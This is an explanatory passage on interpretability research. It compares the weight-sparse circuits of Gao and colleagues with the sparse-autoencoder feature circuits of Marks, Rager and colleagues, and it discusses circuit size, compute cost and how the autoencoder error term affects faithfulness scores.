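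The string circuit is one of the simplest. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day studying each by hand. They also removed some unnecessary nodes that the search had left. The main parts of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses nine of them. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task. Some nodes still had several meanings, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

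Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Making a model sparser at the same total size gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the approach to produce a model as capable as the leading ones.

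Researchers also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one by training the two models' activations to be translatable into each other at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations. This made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. These experiments show that the ordinary model has a direction with the expected effect, but not that it computes its answer through the same steps as the sparse model.

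### Pruning learned features

Another approach leaves the model alone and changes the units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ + b + ε

Here x is the activation vector, each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present. Most of the fᵢ are zero on any given input. The term b is constant across inputs, and ε is the part of x that the sum does not reproduce.

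In the example with two neurons, a good autoencoder would find the directions (1, 1) for plural subjects and (1, −1) for quotation marks. On a plural subject inside quotation marks, the neurons' activations are (2, 0). Removing the quotation feature leaves (1, 1), the same activations as for a plural subject alone, which pruning whole neurons could not achieve.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) build circuits from such features because they consider heads and neurons too mixed in meaning for many practical uses. In one application, a person inspects the features used by a classifier that relies on irrelevant information. Removing those that shouldn't matter for the task makes the classifier generalise better. Removing neurons in the same way would often remove relevant information too. Marks and colleagues also automated both the discovery of model behaviours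 and the building of circuits for them, producing thousands of circuits.

The error ε complicates any faithfulness score for such a circuit. If researchers set it to zero, the model runs on approximate activations and may get worse even with every feature in place. If they keep it, the circuit includes a vector that nobody has interpreted. Suppose a model's logit difference is normally 4 but drops to 3 when all the features remain and the errors are removed. If a circuit that keeps the errors scores 3.8, the errors probably account for some of that score. Reporting the score both with and without the errors would show how much the features explain. Even a small error may matter, because the loss may be very sensitive to changes along its direction.

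Gao and colleagues object that circuits built this way may partly reflect the chosen features instead of the model's own mechanism. They also say that Marks and colleagues' circuits need thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a behaviour, compared with 12 nodes and nine edges in their own circuit for closing a string. But those numbers come from different tasks and different kinds of model, and Marks and colleagues explain models that were not trained to be easy to interpret. A fairer comparison would train sparse autoencoders on Gao and colleagues' ordinary models and prune the features on the same 20 tasks to the same target loss, once with the autoencoders' errors kept and once without them.
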